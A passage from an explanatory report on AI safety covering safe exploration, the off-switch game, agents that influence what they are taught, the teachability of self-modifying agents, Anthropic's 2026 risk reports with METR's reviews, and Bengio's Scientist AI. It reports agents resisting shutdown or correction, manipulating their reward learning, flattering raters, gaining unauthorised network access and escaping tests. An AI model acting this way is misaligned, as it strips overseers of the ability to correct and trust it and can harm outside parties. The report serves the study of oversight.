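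Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. They describe their results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs, and the results depend on exactly what an agent maximises. Omohundro likewise argues that a chess robot that maximises the number in its win counter can change the counter, while one that maximises actual wins gains nothing by doing so.

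A network trained with curiosity rewards is closer to the robot with the counter. It is trained to raise a number that is supposed to measure learning, and it can do so by watching television. It is really a reinforcement-learning agent, so Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't show that it would avoid deceiving itself.

### What a knowledge-seeker might do to others

An agent that has no reason to deceive itself may still have reasons to deceive or injure people. Orseau's agent would try to learn about every part of the world, and laboratories, telescopes and computers would help it learn more. It could need more resources than the chess robot, because it would have far more to find out.

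People would also be among the most informative things to study. Suppose a test on liver cells is expected to yield 0.2 bits of information, while a trial on volunteers is expected to yield 0.9 bits and cause 0.5 injuries. The knowledge-seeker will run the trial. Its developers could subtract a penalty for injuries, but at 1 bit per injury the trial would still score 0.4, twice as much as the cell test. The agent would choose the cell test only if the penalty were above 1.4 bits per injury. Someone would have to set a penalty for every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody had thought of.

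The agent would be careful in some ways. Orseau and colleagues prove that it avoids traps it could never get out of, since a trapped agent can learn little more. For similar reasons, it might protect a rare species while still studying it. But this caution protects only the agent's future learning, so it would not necessarily prevent an experiment that kills a volunteer if the agent could continue with another.

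Ring and Orseau also find that a knowledge-seeker must survive to keep learning, so it has a reason to stop others from modifying it, though survival isn't its only goal. By contrast, they argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box would, under reasonable conditions, act just like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because once it has set its own reward to the maximum, all it has left to do is keep the reward there.

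### The exploration problem

An agent can also do harm by accident, because it doesn't yet know what its actions will do. Suppose each trial of a new procedure has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm. Over 1,000 independent trials, the chance of causing such harm at least once is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, and over 5,000 trials it is more than 99%. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 trials, the risk of each trial would have to be about one in 100,000.

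This calculation assumes that every trial carries the same risk. If the agent learned enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would not exceed 0.2%, however many trials it ran. Exploration is therefore deadly in the long run only if the agent cannot stop taking the same kind of risk.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that agents with a strong guarantee can't stop exploring. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get back to any situation from any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and consider an agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every world whose rules a computer program could carry out. "Optimal" here means that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has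 ended up. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. They then prove that, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary abilities in the real world can always find some way to destroy itself.

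The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that jumping off a cliff has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying a robot, and that the robot has survived 50 jumps and decides never to jump again. In some possible world that fits everything the robot has seen, the 51st jump leads to perfect rewards forever. If that were the real world, the robot would miss the best option for the rest of its life, so it wouldn't be optimal in every world. To keep that guarantee, it has to jump again. The same argument applies after any number of jumps, so the robot can never stop for good. Since each jump has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

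One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on flying all his life. An agent with the guarantee of asymptotic optimality can't accept the possibility of missing out like this. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent with this guarantee, called Inq. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more, to the point that its curiosity distracts it from earning rewards.

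The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to harm to other people. An agent of this kind that works in a laboratory will eventually cause a dangerous leak unless it loses the ability to cause one. People want it to lack that ability, and they can ensure this by never giving it access to the laboratory.

### Why real agents might escape the theorem

No practical agent needs to do well in every possible world. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader pointed out that we can act well without exploring everything, because we can be confident the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen agreed that an optimal course of action exists in the real world, but replied that even realistic uncertainty forces an agent to either give up some knowledge or risk destruction.

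An agent that maximises its expected reward, given its beliefs, can decide to forgo the knowledge. In an example from the paper, one button gives half a point every time. A second button may never give anything, or it may start giving a full point at some unknown step and continue forever. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the second button will never give a point, and it discounts rewards by 10% for each step of delay. On a scale where one point at every step is worth 1, pressing the second button once at the start and then keeping whichever button looks better is worth about 0.59, while always pressing the first is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore.

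If the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets no reward, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never give one. Another try is now worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop exploring. It avoids the outcome in the theorem, but if the button starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent will never find out.

This works well in the example because the agent's initial beliefs are sensible. With other beliefs, it might stop too early, or keep going until it did something irreversible. Cohen's advice in the discussion is "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it," and he would rather leave exploration to a person or another trusted party.

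### Asking a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that follows this advice. It sometimes lets a mentor choose the next action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Otherwise it does whatever it currently predicts will bring the most reward. They prove that Mentee defers to the mentor less and less often, and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

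Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that would give a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of its moves. It earned more than the mentor, and more than Inq and two other exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

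The test was very small, and the mentor had perfect knowledge of the danger. Mentee can also learn only from the kinds of action its mentor is willing to take. If the mentor never tries a promising but unfamiliar treatment, Mentee may never find out that it works. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with mistaken beliefs by making the agent assume the worst. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan π whose value *V* is highest in the worst of the remaining models ν:

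$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Suppose a standard treatment is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent is 80% confident in a model where a new treatment is worth 1, 16% confident in one where it is worth 0.7, and 4% confident in one where it kills the patient and is worth 0. On average the new treatment is worth 0.91, so an ordinary agent would use it. With β at 95%, the pessimistic agent would use it too, because the first two models cover 96% and the worse of them gives 0.7. With β at 97%, it has to include the fatal model, so it stays with the standard treatment.

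Such an agent would rarely try anything new by itself, so it has a mentor, whom it asks when it thinks the mentor might do considerably better. Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is high enough, then with very high probability the agent will never cause a given event unless the mentor has caused it first. The developers don't have to describe the event in advance, which is an advantage over the penalties for injuries.

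For this protection to work, the agent has to compare enormous numbers of possible worlds, which no computer could do in general, and the real world has to be one of them. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. Curing a disease for the first time is as unprecedented as causing a new kind of accident, so a very pessimistic agent would probably defer to its mentor in both cases. It could become very good at what people already do, but people would still have to make the discoveries.

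### Other ways to explore more safely

Developers can also let a supervisor watch the agent and block dangerous actions. This interferes with learning less than asking a mentor, since the agent chooses all its other actions. But Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to think of. That person would be a safe mentor but, as a supervisor, might not recognise the danger when the agent tried the sequence.

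Another method restricts the agent to actions that it can probably undo. It can try any dose on a dish of liver cells, because the laboratory can grow more, but it can't dose a volunteer if the damage might be permanent. The agent therefore can't learn anything that requires an irreversible action, such as how the compound affects people. It also still needs a good enough model to tell which actions are reversible.

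The developers can instead change the score so that the agent prefers predictable results. An agent that loses points for variable outcomes will choose a treatment that always helps a little rather than one that sometimes helps a lot and sometimes kills the patient. But it will also avoid options that look risky only because it knows little about them, which are often the ones it could learn most from.

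Practising in a simulation hurts nobody, but the agent also learns the simulator's errors. If the compound causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a thousand and the simulator omits that reaction, a million simulated patients will all survive. The agent may then be more confident, and more dangerous, than if it had never practised.

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to raising a child. Parents try to arrange their child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. They can do this because they know most of the dangers at home. But people supervising an agent that works with an untested compound may know no more than the agent does about which mistakes would be permanent.

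## How learning by acting affects people's ability to correct a system

Even if people can't tell in advance which mistakes would be permanent, they may be able to step in before a small mistake becomes a large one. This depends on the system's controllability, which is people's practical ability to inspect, correct, retrain or stop it.

If the drug company puts an agent in charge of its liver laboratory, the staff need to see what the agent is doing, including which chemicals it orders. They also need to predict what it will do in new situations, such as when a batch of cells is contaminated. They need to be able to stop it by halting the robots and cutting off its network access. If it turns out to put speed above the safety rules, they need to be able to change its goals, usually by retraining it.

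These four abilities don't always go together. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can study the model, but the developer can no longer stop it, because other people have copies. A strong chess program is easy to switch off, though few people can predict its moves. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done.

If a system learns only from fixed data, developers can examine the data before training and test the model after it has stopped changing. An agent that learns by acting produces its own data and may keep changing after the tests. It may also have a reason to prevent people from interfering.

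### The off-switch game

Avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal for almost any agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about what people want.

Their game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to the person. It is designed to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know *U*, while she does. The robot has three options:

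- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Say the robot believes there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits, the person will allow the action only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

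With a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the other two options:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative, either acting at once or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inequality to the rule that free information never has negative value to a decision maker. The robot learns from the person's choice whether the action is good. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

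This works only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence. If it thought that she pressed the switch at random half of the time, her decision would give it no information. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 × 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

### How learning weakens the reason to defer

Suppose the robot now learns by watching what the person chooses, reading about similar cases and trying the action on a small scale, until it is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

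In the original game, the robot loses nothing by asking, so it still waits. In practice, consulting someone takes time and attention. If each consultation lowers the robot's utility by 0.5, the robot stops asking once it is more than 95% sure.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if asking is free | Waiting, if asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
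| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Learning can therefore gradually weaken an agent's reason to accept correction. This is often desirable, since few people want an assistant that still asks permission for every step after years of good work. The robot would also keep asking about actions it knew could be disastrous. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −10, acting at once would be worth about −0.1 even at 99% confidence, while waiting would still be worth 9.4. But the robot relies on its own estimates of the probability and size of the harm, and if either is too low, it may act without asking when asking would have prevented a disaster.

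### Fallible people and mistaken beliefs

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 when the robot is 60% sure and 8.9 when it is 99% sure. In the second case, the robot does better by acting at once, even if asking has no downside. With these payoffs, it has a reason to wait only if it thinks it is more likely than the person to be wrong.

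Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

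π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and so does the first term. If the person is fallible, the total eventually becomes negative unless the robot's best guess is that the action is worth close to zero.

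The robot's confidence may also be unjustified. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that Nature draws the action's value and the robot has a subjective belief about it. If the robot is 99% sure an action is good, but such actions are good only 60% of the time, it will act without asking, for an average payoff of 2. Asking a reliable person would have given an average of 5.5.

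Developers could make the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. But when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this, the robot became less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones ineffective.

Experience can help here, because an agent that checks its predictions against results can discover that it is overconfident. But this works only for results it measures, so the health agent with the harmful supplement would only become more confident.

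### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

For example, the robot might be able to work out exactly what the person wants by reading her messages. If it starts out 60% sure, disabling the switch and reading the messages is worth 6, while waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. The robot is still uncertain about her preferences, but it has found a better way to resolve the uncertainty than letting her decide. Every new way of investigating the world could similarly make an agent less dependent on people's answers.

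Yudkowsky and other critics have a broader objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to listen to people as long as it expects to learn from them. Once it has learned all it expects to, it may still be uncertain, but it no longer has that reason to listen. It will then do whatever is best on average across the goals it still considers possible. If people object, it will treat the objection as a mistake or as something it has already taken into account.

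A defender of the approach can answer that a good learner would by then know what people want and would no longer need correcting. This is true if the goals it considers possible include the right one and it interprets people's behaviour correctly. If developers leave out the right goal, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to it, and it may become confident in a wrong one. The dispute is therefore largely about whether developers can specify a broad enough set of goals in advance. People usually want to be able to correct a system because they might have specified something wrongly.

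### Agents that influence what they are taught

An agent that learns its goal from people while it works can improve its score by getting better at achieving its current goal or by steering people into teaching it an easier one.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. The child will earn a reward of 10 if they want to be a banker, but only 1 if they want to be a doctor, because becoming a doctor is harder. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so they can choose their goal by choosing which parent to ask.

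Adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother makes the example stranger. With the banker's goal, the child would score 9 after asking her and 10 after asking the father. With the doctor's goal, the scores would be 0 and 1. Asking the father scores higher under either goal. But the child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to the banker's goal and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor's goal and a score of 1.

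Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's choice of actions changes the goal it can expect to end up with. In an uninfluenceable process, by contrast, the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but can't change. They define it by the condition

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

*R* is a possible reward function, *h* is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is a possible world. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about which world it is in, but not which goal is right in that world. If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

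Making a process unriggable, so that the agent can't change the goal it expects on average, isn't enough. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

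An agent may also avoid being taught. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a grid of 12 squares that contained two parents, some money and a stethoscope. An agent could ask either parent whether to pursue the goal of a banker or a doctor. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. While it remained undecided between the two goals, it could collect the money and count half of the banker's reward, for a score of 4.9. Measured by the doctor's reward, which either parent would have told it to use, it scored −0.1.

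One remedy is to define the agent's goal by something the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago can't change what that person wrote. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. Armstrong and colleagues suggest referring to what people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the real envelope, but doing so won't change its goal.

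Preventing an agent from manipulating its own learning process may make the agent harder for people to correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". To make the process uninfluenceable, developers must settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking someone, so it is harder for people to change their minds later.

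How much this matters for a real system depends on how it is trained. Developers usually learn a reward function first and then train the agent to maximise it, which gives the agent less opportunity to influence what it is taught. People's ratings can still reward manipulation. Bengio points out that language models trained on approval learn to flatter, because text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. The model doesn't need to plan this, since the training reinforces flattery. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would learn and act at the same time, with users' satisfaction adjusting the reward. This is much closer to the situation that Armstrong and colleagues analysed, although the agents in that analysis knew exactly how their actions would affect what they were taught, and a real agent would have to discover this.

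### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers normally test a model by freezing its parameters, giving it many tasks and looking for failures. If it completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails seriously on fewer than about one in 1,000 such tasks. But this conclusion applies only to that model and that kind of task. After another month of learning, the agent in the liver laboratory would be a different model, so an earlier test would not cover it.

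Small updates add up. If an update each night changed the agent's behaviour on a random 0.5% of tasks, a year of updates would affect about 84% of them. The company could repeat all 3,000 tests every night if a program could score them, but not if experts had to judge weeks of laboratory work. Copies of the agent would also drift apart as they learned from different laboratories, so a test of one copy would become weaker evidence about the others.

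Some of the difficulty affects fixed models too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its evidence is limited partly because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and because their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. An agent that keeps learning has more opportunities to find out what a test looks like and what happens to systems that fail it.

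Developers can avoid part of the problem by separating experience from learning. The laboratory agent could work with frozen parameters while the company recorded what happened. Once a month, the company could train a new version on the records, test it, and return to the old version if the tests went badly. This gives up the immediate adaptation that Sutton and Javed want. An agent with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour by keeping notes, so the tests have to include long tasks.

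### Keeping a system teachable

If tests of present behaviour soon go out of date, people may need assurance that they can still correct the system later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a safe system must both behave acceptably now and remain teachable. They consider agents that can change how they learn. Such an agent is teachable if, after any series of changes its safeguards allow, it can still take in new information from people and use it in its decisions. That information includes corrections, revised rules and new goals. They use "controllability" more narrowly than this report does, to mean how well people can make a system's current behaviour pass a set of tests.

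Wang and colleagues describe three ways an agent could become harder to teach. While improving at a narrow task, it might lose concepts that the task doesn't require, such as consent. People could then correct it in one case, but it would treat the correction as an isolated exception. It might also change how it learns so that corrections affect it less, while rewards for the task affect it as much as before. Finally, it might adopt a rule to reject any change that would make it easier to correct.

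An agent needn't be hostile to people to end up weakening their corrections. If corrections tend to lower its score, changes that weaken them tend to raise it. Suppose 20 examples are enough to break a bad habit. If the agent learned only a hundredth as much from each correction, people might need about 2,000. It would still do its usual work as well as ever, so tests of that work would not reveal the problem.

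There is good evidence that networks can become harder to teach in general. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Sutton and others in which deep networks gradually lost the ability to learn from new experience, a problem Oak Lab hopes to solve. People would soon notice if a network learned everything more slowly, because it would struggle with new tasks. Wang and colleagues' more worrying claim is that an agent could become bad at learning from corrections while still learning its task well.

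Their own experiment provides little evidence for this. They trained two versions of a simple classifier on artificial data, stopping one after a fixed amount of adjustment and the other after 2.4 times that amount. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, at 91.7% and 91.5%. Both then received the same small set of corrections. On new examples of the same kind, the first improved by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. The difference of 0.0006 is smaller than the reported spread of each figure, which is more than 0.003.

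Neither version chose or made changes to how it learned, so the experiment couldn't show that an agent would make itself less teachable. Wang and colleagues describe it as a toy illustration. It shows how someone might measure teachability separately from competence, but it doesn't establish that the two diverge in advanced systems.

Their practical proposals are still useful. Developers could regularly give a system a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changed, including in related cases that the corrections didn't mention. They could let an agent modify itself only if the change didn't make it worse at its task and it still met a minimum standard for how easily people can correct it. They could also reserve part of the network for corrections, so that training on the task couldn't use it up. Wang and colleagues stress that the agent must not be able to edit these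 checks, because it would then have a reason to loosen them.

A system that learns readily from good corrections will also learn readily from bad ones, so developers have to control who can teach it. They can also keep copies of earlier versions. If the current version stops responding to corrections, they can return to one that still does, as long as they notice in time and the agent can't delete the copies.

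### How much safety depends on limited ability

People may be able to control today's systems mainly because the systems aren't yet capable enough to resist. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models whose goals conflict with what people intend, to be low as of July 2026, after calling it "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Its later claims concern the models' goals and the safeguards around them.

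METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

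The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues write that it removed nothing and that they didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its comments.

An assurance based on a system's limited abilities holds only while those abilities stay limited. The August blog post adds that models now score too close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-driven research was low for the July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

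Learning by acting is meant to remove limits on what a system can do. Developers can at least measure a fixed model's abilities before releasing it. An agent that kept improving as it worked could become more capable than its last assessment showed before the next one was due. People would then need another reason to trust it, such as reliable monitoring or evidence about its goals. Jurkovic and colleagues found these parts of Anthropic's case weaker.

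### Whether acting exposes faults in time

Letting systems act may also make them easier to correct. Developers can't foresee every mistake in a reward function, and they often discover one only when an agent exploits it. Armstrong and colleagues accept that keeping a person in the loop is valuable for this reason, despite the risk of manipulation. A system that has only answered questions may have faults that nobody notices until someone connects it to a laboratory. It is better to find such faults while the system is weak and the damage is small.

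Events in 2026 partly support this, as real misbehaviour seems to have prompted action that theoretical warnings had not. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes that the company had already made. It attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after that summer's incidents, which included OpenAI agents breaking out of a test in July.

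But Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, and they still contributed to the incidents. People can discover a fault without knowing how to remove it, or without treating it as urgent.

People also discovered some incidents late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that more cases involving OpenAI's agents came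 to light in late summer, including agents' use of an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

Correction works best on the faults that are easiest to see. Suppose an agent has 100 obvious faults and 100 concealed ones, and in each round reviewers find and fix 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the concealed ones. They find 100 faults in the first round and 18 in the second. The first round removed only half of the agent's faults, and 90 of the 100 left were concealed, but the drop in faults found makes the agent seem to have improved by more than four-fifths. Training that rewards the agent for passing review may also turn some obvious faults into concealed ones.

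A laboratory agent that spoils a dish of cells alerts its supervisors to a problem while doing little damage. But Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people would have no chance to learn from an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover. Small incidents can help people prevent larger ones, but only if a more capable system fails in similar ways and people act on the warning.

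Developers can get many of the same warnings without giving a system access to the outside world, by trying to provoke misbehaviour in a sealed test environment. This depends on the environment being sealed, which it was not in the four Claude incidents. In each one, the test's instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

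## The proposal for an AI that predicts and explains but has no goals

With Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues hope to train a system that is very unlikely to develop goals. LawZero describes the ideal as a mind that uses its knowledge of the laws of nature to make predictions and has no preference about how things turn out. Earlier work on oracles tried to confine a superintelligence that might already have goals. That approach had a weakness similar to that of a sealed test environment, where one configuration error can let the agent out.

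Bengio and colleagues set out the plan in 2025 without equations. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The plan had two timescales because nobody knew how soon agents would become dangerous. In the short term, researchers would adapt an existing language model to estimate the harm other systems' actions could do. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human drives such as self-preservation.

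The July 2026 paper formalizes the long-term plan with definitions, requirements and a theorem. Developers first relabel the training data. They then train a network called the Predictor, with help from another model, the Explainer, and wrap both in a scaffold that selects which answers to release.

### Separating claims from facts

The relabelling turns every piece of data into a true statement. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true. The Earth does not constantly accelerate upward, but it is true that the Flat Earth Society said on its website in 2025 that it does. Such records include the source and the date. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations count as facts, but even the conclusions of a scientific paper normally count as claims.

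Users can then ask whether a compound damages the liver or what a toxicologist would say about it. An ordinary language model has learned to continue text, so it may predict what a toxicologist would say when the user wants to know whether the compound damages the liver.

Few records outside mathematics and laboratory science are plain facts, so the Predictor might never learn to answer factual questions about other subjects. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever the data include someone's claim that X, the Explainer must list "X is true" among the possible causes of that claim. To explain why someone claimed X, the Predictor then has to estimate how likely X is to be true.

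Suppose the Predictor gives a compound a 50% chance of being harmless, then reads the manufacturer's statement that it is. If the manufacturer would say this with 90% probability when the compound is harmless and 60% when it isn't, the Predictor's estimate rises only to 60%. If the statement came instead from an independent laboratory that would make it with 90% probability when the compound is harmless and 10% when it isn't, the estimate would rise to 90%.

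The scheme depends on the hidden statements keeping their ordinary meaning. This is part of the wider problem of getting a network to report what it has learned, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the programme might be hardest, and he named the risk that these meanings drift. For example, the network might come to use "the compound is harmless" to mean "most experts would call the compound harmless".

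The 2026 paper argues that the network should learn the true meaning because that meaning explains measurements, translations and the claims of many different people at once. The paper presents this as an assumption for researchers to test. The two meanings in the example differ only where expert opinion is wrong, and the archive may contain few measurements to correct the network in those cases.

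### Weighing the explanations

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which combines the evidence in the dataset with a starting assumption called the prior. The prior favours short theories. If a theory *W* takes ℓ(*W*) bits to write down, its weight after seeing the data *D* is

$$P(W \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid W)\cdot 2^{-\ell(W)}$$

Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. Even if it makes the data 50 times as probable as the rival does, it ends up with about a twentieth of the rival's weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this penalty to lower the weight of theories that contain a hidden agenda, because describing an agent and its aims takes extra bits.

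The Predictor averages over theories instead of picking one. Suppose two theories explain the archive equally well, but one implies that a compound injures 2% of patients and the other 40%. A model trained in the ordinary way can settle on either theory, so it may confidently predict 2%. The Predictor's average is 21%, which would give a company good reason to investigate before going further.

No computer can list every theory, so the Predictor only approximates the posterior. It can give a quick, direct answer, or the Explainer can propose a few hidden statements that bear on the question. For a new compound, the Explainer might propose "a liver enzyme turns this compound into a reactive product". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.7, and puts the chance of liver damage at 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, the reasoned answer is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.45.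 Users can read and question the hidden statements. The training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should reduce the Predictor's accuracy.

The system can still miss the best theory. Bengio and colleagues compare its search to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Developers can supply every theory scientists have already proposed, so that the system considers at least those. But if nobody has thought of the true theory, the average will leave it out, and the answer may be overconfident.

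### What the scaffold releases

The Predictor only outputs probabilities, and the scaffold determines how they are used. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a guardrail check in which the Predictor estimates how much releasing the answer, compared with withholding it, would increase the log-odds of some harm *H* that people have specified. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1. With a threshold α of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer because the rise exceeds the threshold.

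The same check can screen the actions of other systems. Bengio's 2026 invited conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, proposes using such predictors to reject dangerous inputs and outputs of untrusted AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends supplementing the Predictor's forecast with independent verification and operational controls.

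Safety rules are often ambiguous, so Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to consider several readings of a rule and block an action that would break the rule under even one plausible reading. This would make it harder for an agent to exploit a loophole, but it would also block some harmless actions.

The check assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. That is reasonable when someone asks how to make a toxin, but less so when a doctor needs to know at once whether two drugs interact. The authors say such cases need a separate analysis.

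### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor could learn to steer events if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards, penalises or selects a version of the Predictor because of the effects of deploying it. For example, developers can't use reinforcement learning to reward it when patients recover or users like an answer.

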